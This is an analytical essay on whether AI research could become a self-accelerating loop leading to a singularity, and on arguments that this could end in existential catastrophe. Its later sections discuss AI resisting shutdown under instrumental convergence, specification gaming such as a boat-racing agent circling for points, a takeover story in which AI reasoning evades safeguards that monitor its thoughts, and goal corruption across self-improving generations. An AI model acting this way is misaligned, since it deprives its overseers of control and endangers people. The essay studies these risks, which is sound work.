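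In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity using data on research staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They analysed the data with two versions of a statistical model. In the baseline version, labour and computing power could easily replace each other, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a software explosion. In the other version, the two were complements, so a shortage would stop it.

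The baseline and the alternative give different results because they count experiments differently. The baseline uses total computing power. The alternative accounts for the growth of the largest models, which means an experiment at that scale takes more computing power than it used to. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many small experiments. But if the largest models also need ten times as much computing power, it can't run any more full-scale experiments than before. Counted this way, computing power for research has grown much more slowly than the total, and the extra researchers can't have substituted for as much of it.

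Which version is better depends on how often an improvement that works in a small model also works in a large one. If it nearly always does, AI researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments. If many improvements only show their value at full scale, the number of full-scale runs limits how fast research can go. Real research probably involves both kinds of improvement, and a company short of chips would presumably concentrate on those it can test in small models.

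METR's finding gives some support to the optimists about substitution, or the pessimists about risk. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its training compute kept growing at its old pace, so something else caused the speedup. But this doesn't show that progress can speed up without more compute, because a company can get more out of each additional chip and still depend on getting more chips.

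### Software, chip design and chip production

Even if computing power does limit research, AI might keep the loop going by producing more of it. In another Forethought paper from 2025, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and other software for its successors. In the chip design loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and produce more chips.

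These loops run at very different speeds, as do the ones Ord listed in AI research. The software loop would probably start first and run fastest, but it is limited to a fixed stock of chips. The hardware loops are slower but can go on for longer because they keep adding chips.

METR's finding concerns the software loop, since AI assistants at Anthropic mostly write code, run experiments and analyse results. We can infer very little from a doubling of software progress at one company about how quickly AI could speed up the construction of a chip factory, which also depends on machinery, permits and electricity.

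A weak software loop could also become self-sustaining with help from the others. If λ/β is 0.8, software progress slows down as long as the number of chips is fixed. But the combined loop would accelerate if every doubling in software efficiency also led to at least 20% more computing power, through better chip design or more factories. This assumes a simple model in which the extra computing power just runs more AI researchers. Factories would slow every turn of the loop, though, so people outside the companies would have much more time to notice it than with software alone.

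## Whether the future beyond a singularity can be predicted

Vinge thought people could not know what a self-sustaining feedback loop in AI research would produce. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Vinge's 1983 prediction that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". Ten years later, Vinge wrote that people would have to discard their models at that point. He thought science fiction writers were already running into "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed too far ahead to foresee, and by 1993 he thought the same was true of interplanetary ones.

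The more strictly one reads the claim that the future beyond a singularity is unpredictable, the less room it leaves for risk analysis. It could mean that nobody can predict anything about that future. It could mean that nobody can predict which actions a smarter agent will take, although people can predict some of what it will achieve. Or it could mean only that forecasts get worse.

### If nobody can predict anything

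In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) includes several attacks on the strict version. Bostrom pointed out that this version is a claim about what anyone could ever know, not just what people know now. He wrote that if it were true, nobody would have any reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good outcome.

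Bostrom also gave examples of things he thought people could predict. If several superintelligent agents competed, economics should explain some of their behaviour. More importantly, people will create these minds and can influence what they value, and a very powerful agent will make the world fit its values. So someone who knows those values knows roughly where the world is heading, though they might still have no idea what it would be like to live there or, for example, what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure.

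This depends on the makers giving the system the values they intended, and Bostrom allowed that they might fail by mistake. But even a conditional prediction refutes the claim that nobody can predict anything.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event is predictable to some extent whenever there is reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it would have been silly to give them equal chances. Physics and mathematics rule out some outcomes even for a superintelligence. It almost certainly couldn't send signals faster than light, and some computing problems provably have no efficient solution. Nielsen conceded that these limits are not the most interesting things to know, and he wasn't sure that anybody could say much about politics or the economy in a world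 with superintelligence.

In his replies, Vinge defended only the weaker claim that superhuman intelligence would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He still had an intuition that the stronger claim was right, but said he had no "killer argument" for it. He also wrote that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about what superhumans might be like is a matter of life and death, which would make no sense if such speculation were hopeless.

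### Goldfish and butterflies

Vinge's intuition came largely from an analogy in which superhumans are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson objected that minds can't be ranked so that each is incomprehensible to all those below it. Goldfish fail to understand people because they apparently can't think abstractly at all. Since people can think abstractly and have sciences of the mind, he saw little reason to think that no one could explain the new minds to us.

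That seems right, but understanding an explanation is much easier than working out the answer yourself. Most students can follow a proof that they would never have found. Hanson's argument shows that a superintelligence could probably make itself understood, if it wanted to. Somebody assessing risks has to predict what it will do, and can't count on an honest explanation.

Hal Finney, a programmer, took the analogy more literally in the email discussion that followed, collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues' *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He wrote that insects don't understand anything, but their behaviour amounts to a crude model of the world that includes people. A butterfly avoids large animals, and some people do try to catch butterflies, so the model is correct at that level of detail. Humans might likewise make simple, correct predictions about minds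 far beyond their own.

The example is less comforting than Finney made it sound. Avoiding large animals helps a butterfly escape a child with a net, but it doesn't help when the butterfly's meadow is turned into a car park, which kills far more butterflies than children do. The butterfly's model works for the kind of threat butterflies have faced for millions of years, but not for this one, which people introduced.

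### Predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky (2007) illustrated the strict claim with the chess computer Deep Blue: to know where it will move, you have to play as well as it does. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) used chess to show what remains predictable. He imagined Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster called Mr. G. A weak player watching the game can only guess at the best move, and will make the same guess whichever of the two is about to play. Since believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change these guesses, Yudkowsky argues that the belief amounts to a prediction that Kasparov will win.

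The observer can predict the likely result over a series of games with almost no ability to predict Kasparov's moves. If the observer guesses one move in three correctly, the chance of guessing all forty of Kasparov's moves is about one in twelve billion billion. But if Kasparov's rating is 250 points higher than his opponent's, which is roughly right for a world champion against an ordinary grandmaster, by the standard rating formula he should score about 81% of the points over a series of games.

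The prediction also depends on knowing what Kasparov wants, as a reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out in a comment. If Kasparov has decided to let a nervous child win, his skill makes his loss more certain. Similarly, someone who knows only that a system is superintelligent can predict that it will tend to get what it aims for, but not whether the results will be good or bad. That also requires knowing what the system aims for and whether that is acceptable to people.

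Whether a stronger player will predictably win also depends on the rules of the game. Kasparov can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because correct play always leads to a draw. A large advantage in ability makes a win predictable only if the game lets the better player use it. We don't know how far the real world does, though the delays from experiments and factories described in earlier sections are one limit. War and politics also have much vaguer rules than chess, so the stronger side may find moves that the weaker side didn't know were possible.

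Risk analysis is still possible under this moderate version of Vinge's claim. An analyst can't list the steps by which a hostile superintelligence would defeat its opponents, just as a weaker chess player can't predict Kasparov's moves, so it is unreasonable for a critic to demand the list. But a critic can fairly ask for evidence about the system's aims, its ability relative to its opponents, and what the situation allows. The answer "it would think of something" addresses only its ability, not its aims or situation.

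### Forecasts that get worse

The mildest version of the unpredictability claim, and the hardest to dispute, is that predictions always get harder the further ahead one looks, whatever the starting date. Hanson (1998) made this point in an email headed *Re: The Singularity* and contrasted it with the much stronger claim that prediction fails beyond one special time. In his comments on Vinge, he saw no sharp horizon, only vision fading into "a fog of possibilities, as usual".

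Accelerating growth could, however, make a gradual loss of predictability look much like a fixed limit. In the r = 2 growth model, capability doubles after 5, 7.5 and 8.75 years and reaches infinity after ten. A good forecaster who could predict two doublings ahead would see seven and a half years ahead at the start, less than four years ahead after five years, and less than two years ahead after seven and a half. The forecasts would always cover three quarters of the time left before year ten and never extend past it, even though each doubling had become no harder to forecast.

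This is probably the best interpretation of Vinge's wall, but it depends on the infinity. If no doubling can take less than three months, the same forecaster can always see at least six months ahead. That would still be too little warning for a government that needs two years to pass a law.

When forecasts are poor but not worthless, people can prepare for a range of problems without relying on a single forecast. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes this approach. It lists challenges such as new weapons, a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. On Vinge's strict view, most of these lie beyond the point where prediction is possible. The list could be badly wrong in places and still be useful, as long as early work helps with some of the problems.

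### Unknowable and probably fatal

A common objection to people who worry about superintelligence is that they contradict themselves by saying both that nobody can know what it will do and that it will probably kill everyone.

The objection succeeds against anyone who holds the strict claim. Total ignorance doesn't make catastrophe likely, or even a fifty-fifty chance, since that figure comes from dividing the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", and a different division would give a different figure. Ignorance doesn't support optimism either. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the world was past the event horizon, but he also predicted that people would keep adapting to almost anything. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was clearly the opposite. Both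 men are predicting what lies beyond the horizon, so neither can appeal to the claim that nothing beyond it can be predicted.

The objection fails against the moderate claim. A beginner playing Kasparov can't predict his moves but is right to expect to lose.

One can also argue for pessimism without knowing exactly what would go wrong. People need many things to stay roughly as they are, including the temperature, the air and the food supply. Suppose there are twenty such conditions, and a superintelligence changes the world so much that each has only a 90% chance of still holding. If the chances are independent, the chance that all twenty still hold is only about 12%.

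But the argument depends on two large assumptions: that the superintelligence will change the world drastically, and that it will do so without regard for whether people can still live there. If it acts to keep people alive, it will maintain all twenty conditions together, so the chances aren't independent. If it has little effect on the physical world, each chance is far higher than 90%. Anyone who makes this argument is therefore already claiming to know something about what happens after the singularity. That isn't a contradiction, but the assumptions need evidence of their own.

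### What happened to AI 2027

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is an unusually good test of forecasting the period before a singularity because it is so specific. In the scenario, AI agents in mid-2025 are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, AI assistance lets the leading company improve its algorithms 50% faster. AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent around the end of that year. The scenario then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone.

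In early 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and that most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, eight months of progress in the scenario would take about a year in reality. One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software faults. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75%.

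That is a good result for such a detailed forecast, which got the direction right but the speed wrong. It calls for some caution because the forecasters graded their own work, and a description such as "impressive but unreliable" leaves a lot of room for judgment.

Stretching the rest of the scenario by the same factor puts the superhuman programmer around March 2028 and superintelligence in spring 2029. But this assumes that real progress stays at 65% of the scenario's pace, and there is no good reason why it should. In the scenario, progress speeds up sharply in 2027 because AI takes over the research. Real progress could fall further behind if that feedback turns out weak, or catch up if it turns out strong. The rough estimate in the last section, that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026, is compatible with the predicted 50% speed-up having arrived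 somewhat late, but it is too uncertain to rule out several other explanations.

The grading provides little evidence about Vinge's horizon because it covers only events before that horizon. The forecasters had warned that their uncertainty rose substantially after 2026. Up to then they could mostly extend trends in computing power and test scores, but later events depended on how much AI would speed up its own development. They compared predicting superhuman AI in 2027 to predicting the course of a third world war. A good score for 2025 is evidence that they understand how AI companies work, but it is much weaker evidence about the endings, which depend on the AI systems' goals and what governments do.

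### Whether anyone would notice

Vinge expected the event that sets off the singularity to surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they had only been adjusting some parameters. But he listed symptoms of its approach, such as machines taking over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace faster. He thought the time an idea needed to enter the wider culture had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted this might just be his own imagination getting old.

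In 1998 Vinge added a better symptom of an approaching singularity. He would bet against a singularity if engineers kept building large computer systems by deterministic methods, but would bet on one if they turned to methods more like biology and the most powerful systems came to resemble animals more than machinery. Companies now train their most powerful models on data, without specifying their behaviour line by line, and often can't say in advance how a model will behave. This is fairly close to what he described and supports his judgement about software, but it doesn't show that a singularity has arrived.

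Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people will only be able to identify the singularity in hindsight. From any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that a moment is critical is not evidence that it is. Sam Altman had used the same fact to explain why living through the singularity would feel manageable.

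Seth's point holds for exponential growth, where the doubling time is constant. In faster-than-exponential growth the doubling time shrinks, and people can measure that while it happens, as METR tried to do at Anthropic. But they can't measure it precisely enough to name the week when something irreversible happened.

Bostrom compares the singularity to a black hole. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports his remark that someone who falls in glides over the event horizon and is cut off forever from the rest of the universe, while everything still seems the same as before. So we can't tell from the absence of a visible break whether we have already crossed. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass, but nobody has a comparable way to locate the threshold for AI.

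### The people who say it has begun

People were saying that the singularity had already happened before today's AI existed. In the 1998 discussion, Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought a gentle version had taken place centuries earlier. Damien Sullivan, another participant, argued that corporations are already superhuman minds, since they design airliners that no single person fully understands. Yudkowsky, who thought at the time that he could build a superhuman AI with a large enough project, wrote that humanity had passed the point of no return in 1996.

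The recent declarations come from people who run AI companies. Elon Musk used the black-hole image almost four months before Altman's essay, where press accounts often start.

| Date | Who | What he claimed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2025 | Elon Musk | We are "on the event horizon of the singularity" | Klainerman |
| 10 June 2025 | Sam Altman | We are "past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Altman |
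| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Humanity stands in the "foothills of the singularity" | The Week |
| Summer 2026 | Elon Musk | The singularity has arrived | The Week |
| July 2026 | Sam Altman | The world is now in the singularity | An earlier section |

It is unclear which of the two summer statements came first. Altman made his remark in July, and The Week puts Musk's post a few weeks earlier. But Live Science reports that Musk pointed to AI systems hacking outside organisations. If he meant the July break-in at Hugging Face, his post is unlikely to have come weeks before Altman's remark.

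Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI companies, replied that none of these executives had defined what they meant. He is right, so the only way to check their claims is to test them against possible definitions.

Fortune (2025) took Altman's event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. If AI only has to help people improve it, the world had passed that point by the time Altman wrote, and arguably long before. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since flint, and in computing since the compiler. If AI has to improve itself without people, the world had not passed that point, by Altman's own account. In the same essay, he called the existing process a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code autonomously.

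Klainerman applies the stricter test and concludes that no system passes. He grants that some programs already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, has found better algorithms for training the language model it runs on. But he compares this with chemists who can make many components of a living cell but can't get them to sustain one another. The comparison is a useful warning against mistaking a collection of components for a loop, but it is less useful for judging acceleration, because a loop can speed up a great deal while people still do part of the work.

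Vinge defined the singularity as a point beyond which prediction fails, and Altman's behaviour doesn't fit that definition. Right after declaring the horizon crossed, Altman forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights and that 2027 might bring robots able to do real tasks. The forecast for 2026, made a year and a half ahead, has held up rather well, judging by the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced that year, although Klainerman doubts that they show conceptual originality.

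According to Live Science, Musk said the singularity had arrived because AI systems had exceeded their supposed limits by hacking outside systems and solving open mathematical problems. Whether achievements or failures, these events show what AI can do at one moment, not that progress is sustaining itself or that anyone has lost the ability to foresee it. Hassabis's foothills metaphor commits him to the least, because someone in the foothills may be years from the top or may turn back.

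Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI becoming conscious as speculative and "made up", according to The Week. The singularity and consciousness are separate questions, since a feedback loop in AI research doesn't require any machine to be conscious. Bostrom, who was more careful, saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought that current systems still couldn't keep learning. He compared working with one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

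If the singularity is like a black hole, its horizon is a point of no return, which raises the question of whether people could still stop. Marcus says that they could switch the systems off, and that mainly greed prevents them. But if a company never stops, the outcome is the same whether or not it could have. Vinge thought in 1993 that competition had already ruled out stopping, because any country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. On that view, the point of no return came before any superhuman machine existed, and it resulted from competition among governments and companies rather than from anything about AI.

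## How a singularity could end in existential catastrophe

A fast and unpredictable future could still be good. Anyone who concludes that a singularity would endanger humanity has to explain who would end up in control and why that would be bad for people. In the best-known explanation, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, AI quickly passes the human level, and one system, or the group that controls it, gains an advantage that nobody else can match. The goals of that system or group conflict with human survival or human control, and the result is permanent.

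If this is right, building such an AI is an existential event, meaning its outcome determines whether humanity survives and keeps its potential. But the argument has five premises, and only some depend on an intelligence explosion.

### Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions

In Thorstad's summary of the argument, which he goes on to criticise, Bostrom thinks a takeoff is highly likely to be either fast (lasting minutes, hours or days) or moderate (months or years). A takeoff that quick would probably give a single project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. The project's superintelligence could then form a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

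What the system would do with that power depends on its goals, and Bostrom relies on two theses about them. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with many different final goals. Even a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to buy more computers, and it would prove more theorems if nobody switched it off. Such a system could threaten people without being hostile, because people use the same resources and might interfere.

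Yudkowsky puts more weight on the lack of a second chance. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) adopts his point that people have to solve the alignment problem on the first critical try, because a system in control of crucial decisions won't let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. Engineers usually make aircraft safer by studying crashes, but that method would no longer work after an AI takeover.

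Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also published a takeover story in 2025. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) points out that the AI in the story comes to think in a language whose content differs from ours, so safeguards that look for bad thoughts stop working. The takeover consists of fairly mundane steps that a human reader can follow. Conitzer suspects Yudkowsky and Soares kept them mundane to make the story convincing.

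### Where the argument needs an explosion

AI could pass the human level through steady work by human engineers, without an explosion. But the main reason to expect a fast takeoff is the feedback loop in AI research, so most of the dispute about growth bears on the premise about speed.

A decisive advantage doesn't require an intelligence explosion either, but it is much harder to get without one. Bostrom acknowledges that a slower takeoff gives other projects time to compete and everyone else time to react. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not turn that monopoly into lasting control of the world. This is only one case, and the United States had few bombs and may not have wanted such control, but it shows that even a long lead in a powerful technology may not be decisive.

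Ordinary training can give an AI system goals that conflict with its developers' goals. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), gives two examples. Developers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Another system learned to collect shields in a world with monsters and kept collecting them in a world without monsters, where shields were useless. Both failures were harmless and easy to see. An intelligence explosion wouldn't cause this kind of mistake, but it would leave less time to notice one.

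Extinction is permanent however it happens, but a claim that people would permanently lose control has to explain why they could never regain it. A decisive advantage would supply that explanation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need separate arguments. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to show that attempts to intervene would fail and that no group would survive and adapt. Evidence that an AI can break into computers supports an early step in that argument but does little to support the later ones.

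An argument with this many steps can be plausible at each step and still have a conclusion that is probably false. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. A 33% chance of existential catastrophe would still be an enormous risk, and it counts only one path to catastrophe.

### How self-improvement adds to the danger

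Ord lists four ways recursive self-improvement could increase existential risk, although his paper is mostly about growth. None requires a mathematical singularity, and each could begin while people still do some of the research.

Self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities could advance faster while safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding lag behind. If AI research went ten times as fast as today, a parliament that took two years to pass a law would pass it after twenty years' worth of progress at today's pace. AI researchers raised this worry in 17 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Field, Douglas and Krueger. In 18, they said that automating AI research would amplify all the other risks from AI.

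AI might speed up safety research as well, and many people at AI companies hope to automate it. Conitzer welcomes the help but thinks full automation is close to a contradiction, because whoever builds an AI to do all the remaining alignment research is doing the last piece of human alignment work and has to get it right. He also doubts people could stay in control by approving each step. Experienced judges may already find it hard to overrule a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk, and it would be much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its successor is safe.

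A single misaligned system could also corrupt all its successors if it helps design them. Goals could change even without sabotage. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a process that improves AI can also alter the safeguards, so developers have to recheck their guarantees after each revision. If each generation had a 99% chance of keeping the intended goals, the chance that fifty in a row would keep them would be about 61%.

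A misaligned system would face the same difficulty, however. Bales and colleagues report an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't control the goals of the improved version. If goals are hard to pass on, one misaligned system is less likely to corrupt a long line of successors, but developers would find it just as hard to keep good goals in place.

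Ord's next mechanism is that larger jumps between models leave society fewer chances to learn from moderately dangerous ones. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and AI becomes dangerous once it is about a thousand times as capable as today. If capability doubles every year, thirty releases come before that point. If it doubles every month, each release is sixteen times as capable as the last, and only two come before it. The company could release models more often, but people would then have less time to study each one. Conitzer gives a reason to think such study matters. Leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the last two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them.

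### What a three-month lead is worth

Ord's remaining mechanism is that faster progress widens the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If two companies follow the same path three months apart, the leader's capability is 2^(3/D) times its rival's, where D is the doubling time in months. The leader is therefore 1.19 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

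If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the gap keeps growing. In the earlier r = 2 example, where capability reaches infinity after ten years, a three-month lead makes the leader only 2.5% more capable at the start, but twice as capable three months before the end and six times as capable with eighteen days left.

Whether a factor of 8 is decisive depends on what is being measured. In the growth model that Ord adapts from Jones, capability means efficiency, so the leader could run eight times as many AI workers on the same chips. A rival with eight times as many chips would match it. The calculation also assumes that the rival can't steal the leader's model or hire its staff. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to dominate the others, because software can be copied perfectly for free and differences between systems would compound. But a rival that stole the leader's model could copy it just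 as easily, closing a three-month gap within hours.

The lead also matters this much only while progress continues. Ord expects an explosion to level off at some point. If the leader reaches a ceiling, the rival reaches it three months later and the gap disappears. To gain lasting dominance, the leader would have to use those months to do something the rival could neither prevent nor undo.

What it could do in that time depends on what sort of AI it has. At a meeting in October 2026 organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer found that people discussing the same process had very different results in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks computers and proves theorems but affects the physical world only through existing equipment. Others imagined AI that runs robot factories and builds new ones, but still reasons in ways that people can follow. Still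 others imagined AI whose concepts are so far beyond us that we couldn't meaningfully judge its plans.

Three months might be long enough to disable a rival's computers, but it is probably too short to build an army of robots unless the factories already exist or the AI finds much faster ways to build them. The case for a decisive advantage depends heavily on which kind of AI to expect, and Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show that.

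### Should doubt about the singularity reassure us?

Thorstad doubts that the growth needed for a singularity can be sustained. He argues that if a singularity is improbable, so is the sudden appearance of an all-powerful AI, and the case for existential risk loses much of its support. He praises attempts to argue for the risk without a singularity, but thinks anyone making such an argument faces three hurdles. They have to show that an AI could achieve dominance even though its rivals had time to respond. They also have to show that an AI without superpowers could cause an existential catastrophe, when scholars increasingly agree that even deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. And if the danger is further off, they have to explain why people should act now rather than leave the problem to later generations, who will be richer and better informed.

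Bales and colleagues review the argument that AI systems may seek power because power is useful for most goals. These systems may gain power and then come into conflict with people over resources and control. Companies and governments may deploy them anyway, because they dismiss the danger, because they are competing with each other, or because a system behaves well during testing and becomes dangerous only afterwards.

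An AI could get power by being far more capable than people, and an intelligence explosion is one way to produce such an AI. But the review describes two other routes. Developers can copy software easily, so there could be an enormous number of AI systems that would hold great collective power if they cooperated, even if none were superintelligent. People could also voluntarily hand over power because the systems are useful, for example by letting them control military drones.

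Someone who doubts that an explosion will happen should therefore lower their estimate of the risk, but not to zero. The total risk is the chance of an explosion times the risk if one happens, plus the chance of no explosion times the risk without one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% with an explosion and 5% without one. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of an explosion from 50% to 10% should then lower their estimate of the total risk from 12.5% to 6.5%. If there were no risk without an explosion, the total would fall from 10% to 2%.

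So Thorstad is right that doubt about an intelligence explosion should lower concern, as long as an explosion makes catastrophe more likely. How much it should lower concern depends on the other ways AI could gain power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose argument doesn't rely on a singularity, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. Thorstad replies that Carlsmith says too little about how ordinary abilities such as hacking and persuasion would let AI disempower humanity permanently. This is the hardest of the three hurdles. AI might gain power through large numbers of systems or a voluntary handover, but showing that this would lead to a permanent catastrophe takes a further argument.

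Showing that the risk is urgent is easier than it looks, because a slow takeoff could still start soon. A limited jump in ability, which Thorstad's objections don't rule out, might also be enough for an AI to overpower its opponents.

Bales and colleagues add that an intelligence explosion could be a result of power-seeking as well as a cause. A misaligned system might improve itself because greater ability would help it reach its goals. Someone who becomes less worried about power-seeking therefore has one less reason to expect an explosion.

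The power-seeking argument also has weak points. It assumes that AI systems will have goals in the relevant sense, but the researcher Eric Drexler thinks that people could and should build advanced AI without them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that safety depends more on the goals that systems actually develop, which developers and training will narrow down, than on what would be useful for goals in general. Bales and colleagues think that both sides should say more about which goals future systems are likely to have. This seems a more promising line of research than further debate about every possible goal.

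### Two notions of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2021, which Bales and colleagues summarise. Müller and Cannon say that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is skill at finding the means to a given end, and they accept that a system could have that skill together with almost any goal. But they think that only a system with a richer, general intelligence could threaten humanity, and that this kind of intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them.

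They argue that a system with general intelligence would look for rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep its original goal. If they are right, neither sense of "intelligence" supports the whole argument, because an AI that is only good at finding means wouldn't be dangerous enough, and one with general intelligence might give up its dangerous goal.

Bales and colleagues reply that people can reflect on their goals, yet some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without changing theirs. If general intelligence and dangerous goals so often occur together in people, it is unclear why they would rarely do so in AI.

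According to the review, the argument can also be made without the disputed word "intelligence". To gain power, a system needs to be very good at certain tasks, such as developing weapons, spreading misinformation and making money, but it doesn't need a single quality called general intelligence. To answer this version, Müller and Cannon would have to show that no system can be good enough at these tasks without also questioning its aims, which is a much stronger claim.

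Reflection doesn't guarantee kindness either. An agent has to judge its goals by some standard, and if it uses its present goals, it will usually find reasons to keep them. A set of goals can also be coherent and include no concern for people. Reflection would reliably lead to ethical goals only if there were moral truths that any good reasoner would discover, and if discovering them were enough to change the reasoner's behaviour. Thorstad mentions that more intelligent systems might be better at moral reasoning, but he adds the condition that they have suitable moral motivation. The objection gives some reason to hope that an advanced AI might abandon a harmful goal, but by the same reasoning it might abandon a good goal that its developers had instilled.

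### A filter with two outcomes

In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, Jakub Growiec (2024) describes transformative AI as a filter for human civilisation, which will either grow much faster or vanish once the technology arrives. He expects this within one to four decades and thinks extinction is the default outcome unless people solve the alignment problem. If they do, he expects an acceleration comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and thinks AI would also make humanity less vulnerable to other existential risks.

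The image of a filter leaves out anything in between, such as AI that changes most jobs while people remain in charge. Growiec and the Austrian economist Klaus Prettner later built a model that includes such cases. By transformative AI, they mean machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, a stricter definition than Karnofsky's. They write the probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, as

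p(doom) = p₁p₂[p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within some period, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. The chance that its goals are misaligned from the start is p₃. If they are aligned at first, p₄ is the chance that the AI is not *corrigible*, which in this model means it can't correct its goals as it learns more. For example, if p₁ is 80%, p₂ is 50%, and p₃ and p₄ are both 20%, the probability of doom is 14.4%.

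Growiec and Prettner assume that a takeover is irreversible and puts a single AI in charge. They also assume that without a takeover, AI poses no existential risk and slow human decisions prevent explosive growth. This rules out explosive growth under human control, so readers who think that possible will find the model's choice between explosive growth and safety from AI takeover too stark. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the total risk.

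After a takeover, things can go wrong in five ways. The AI might pursue some good other than human welfare and use up everything people need. Its definition of human welfare might omit something essential, such as oxygen, or include something lethal, such as a new drug. It might ignore side effects that build up as the economy grows. Or it might stop working after people have come to depend on it. Several of these disasters could happen long after the takeover, so people wouldn't necessarily be safe even if it went well at first.

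### How much risk is a boom worth?

Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, either everyone dies or consumption grows by 5% to 40% a year. The next table shows the results when the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

How much risk the planner accepts depends mostly on how much extra consumption adds to welfare. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption C, every doubling of C adds the same amount of welfare, with no upper limit. If welfare is instead 1 − 1/C, it can never exceed 1 however rich people become, so the planner is more averse to risk.

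| Growth per year after takeover | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, welfare = log C | The same, welfare = 1 − 1/C |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 1 in 183,000 |
| 10% | 19.5% | 1 in 117,000 |
| 20% | 34.9% | 1 in 94,000 |
| 30% | 45.4% | 1 in 87,000 |
| 40% | 52.9% | 1 in 84,000 |

Growiec and Prettner consider the more cautious planner realistic and conclude that people should build transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below about one in a hundred thousand. They report that the heads of leading AI companies have put the probability of doom at about 10–25%. A planner with logarithmic welfare who expected growth of 30% would accept that risk, but it is far higher than the cautious planner would accept.

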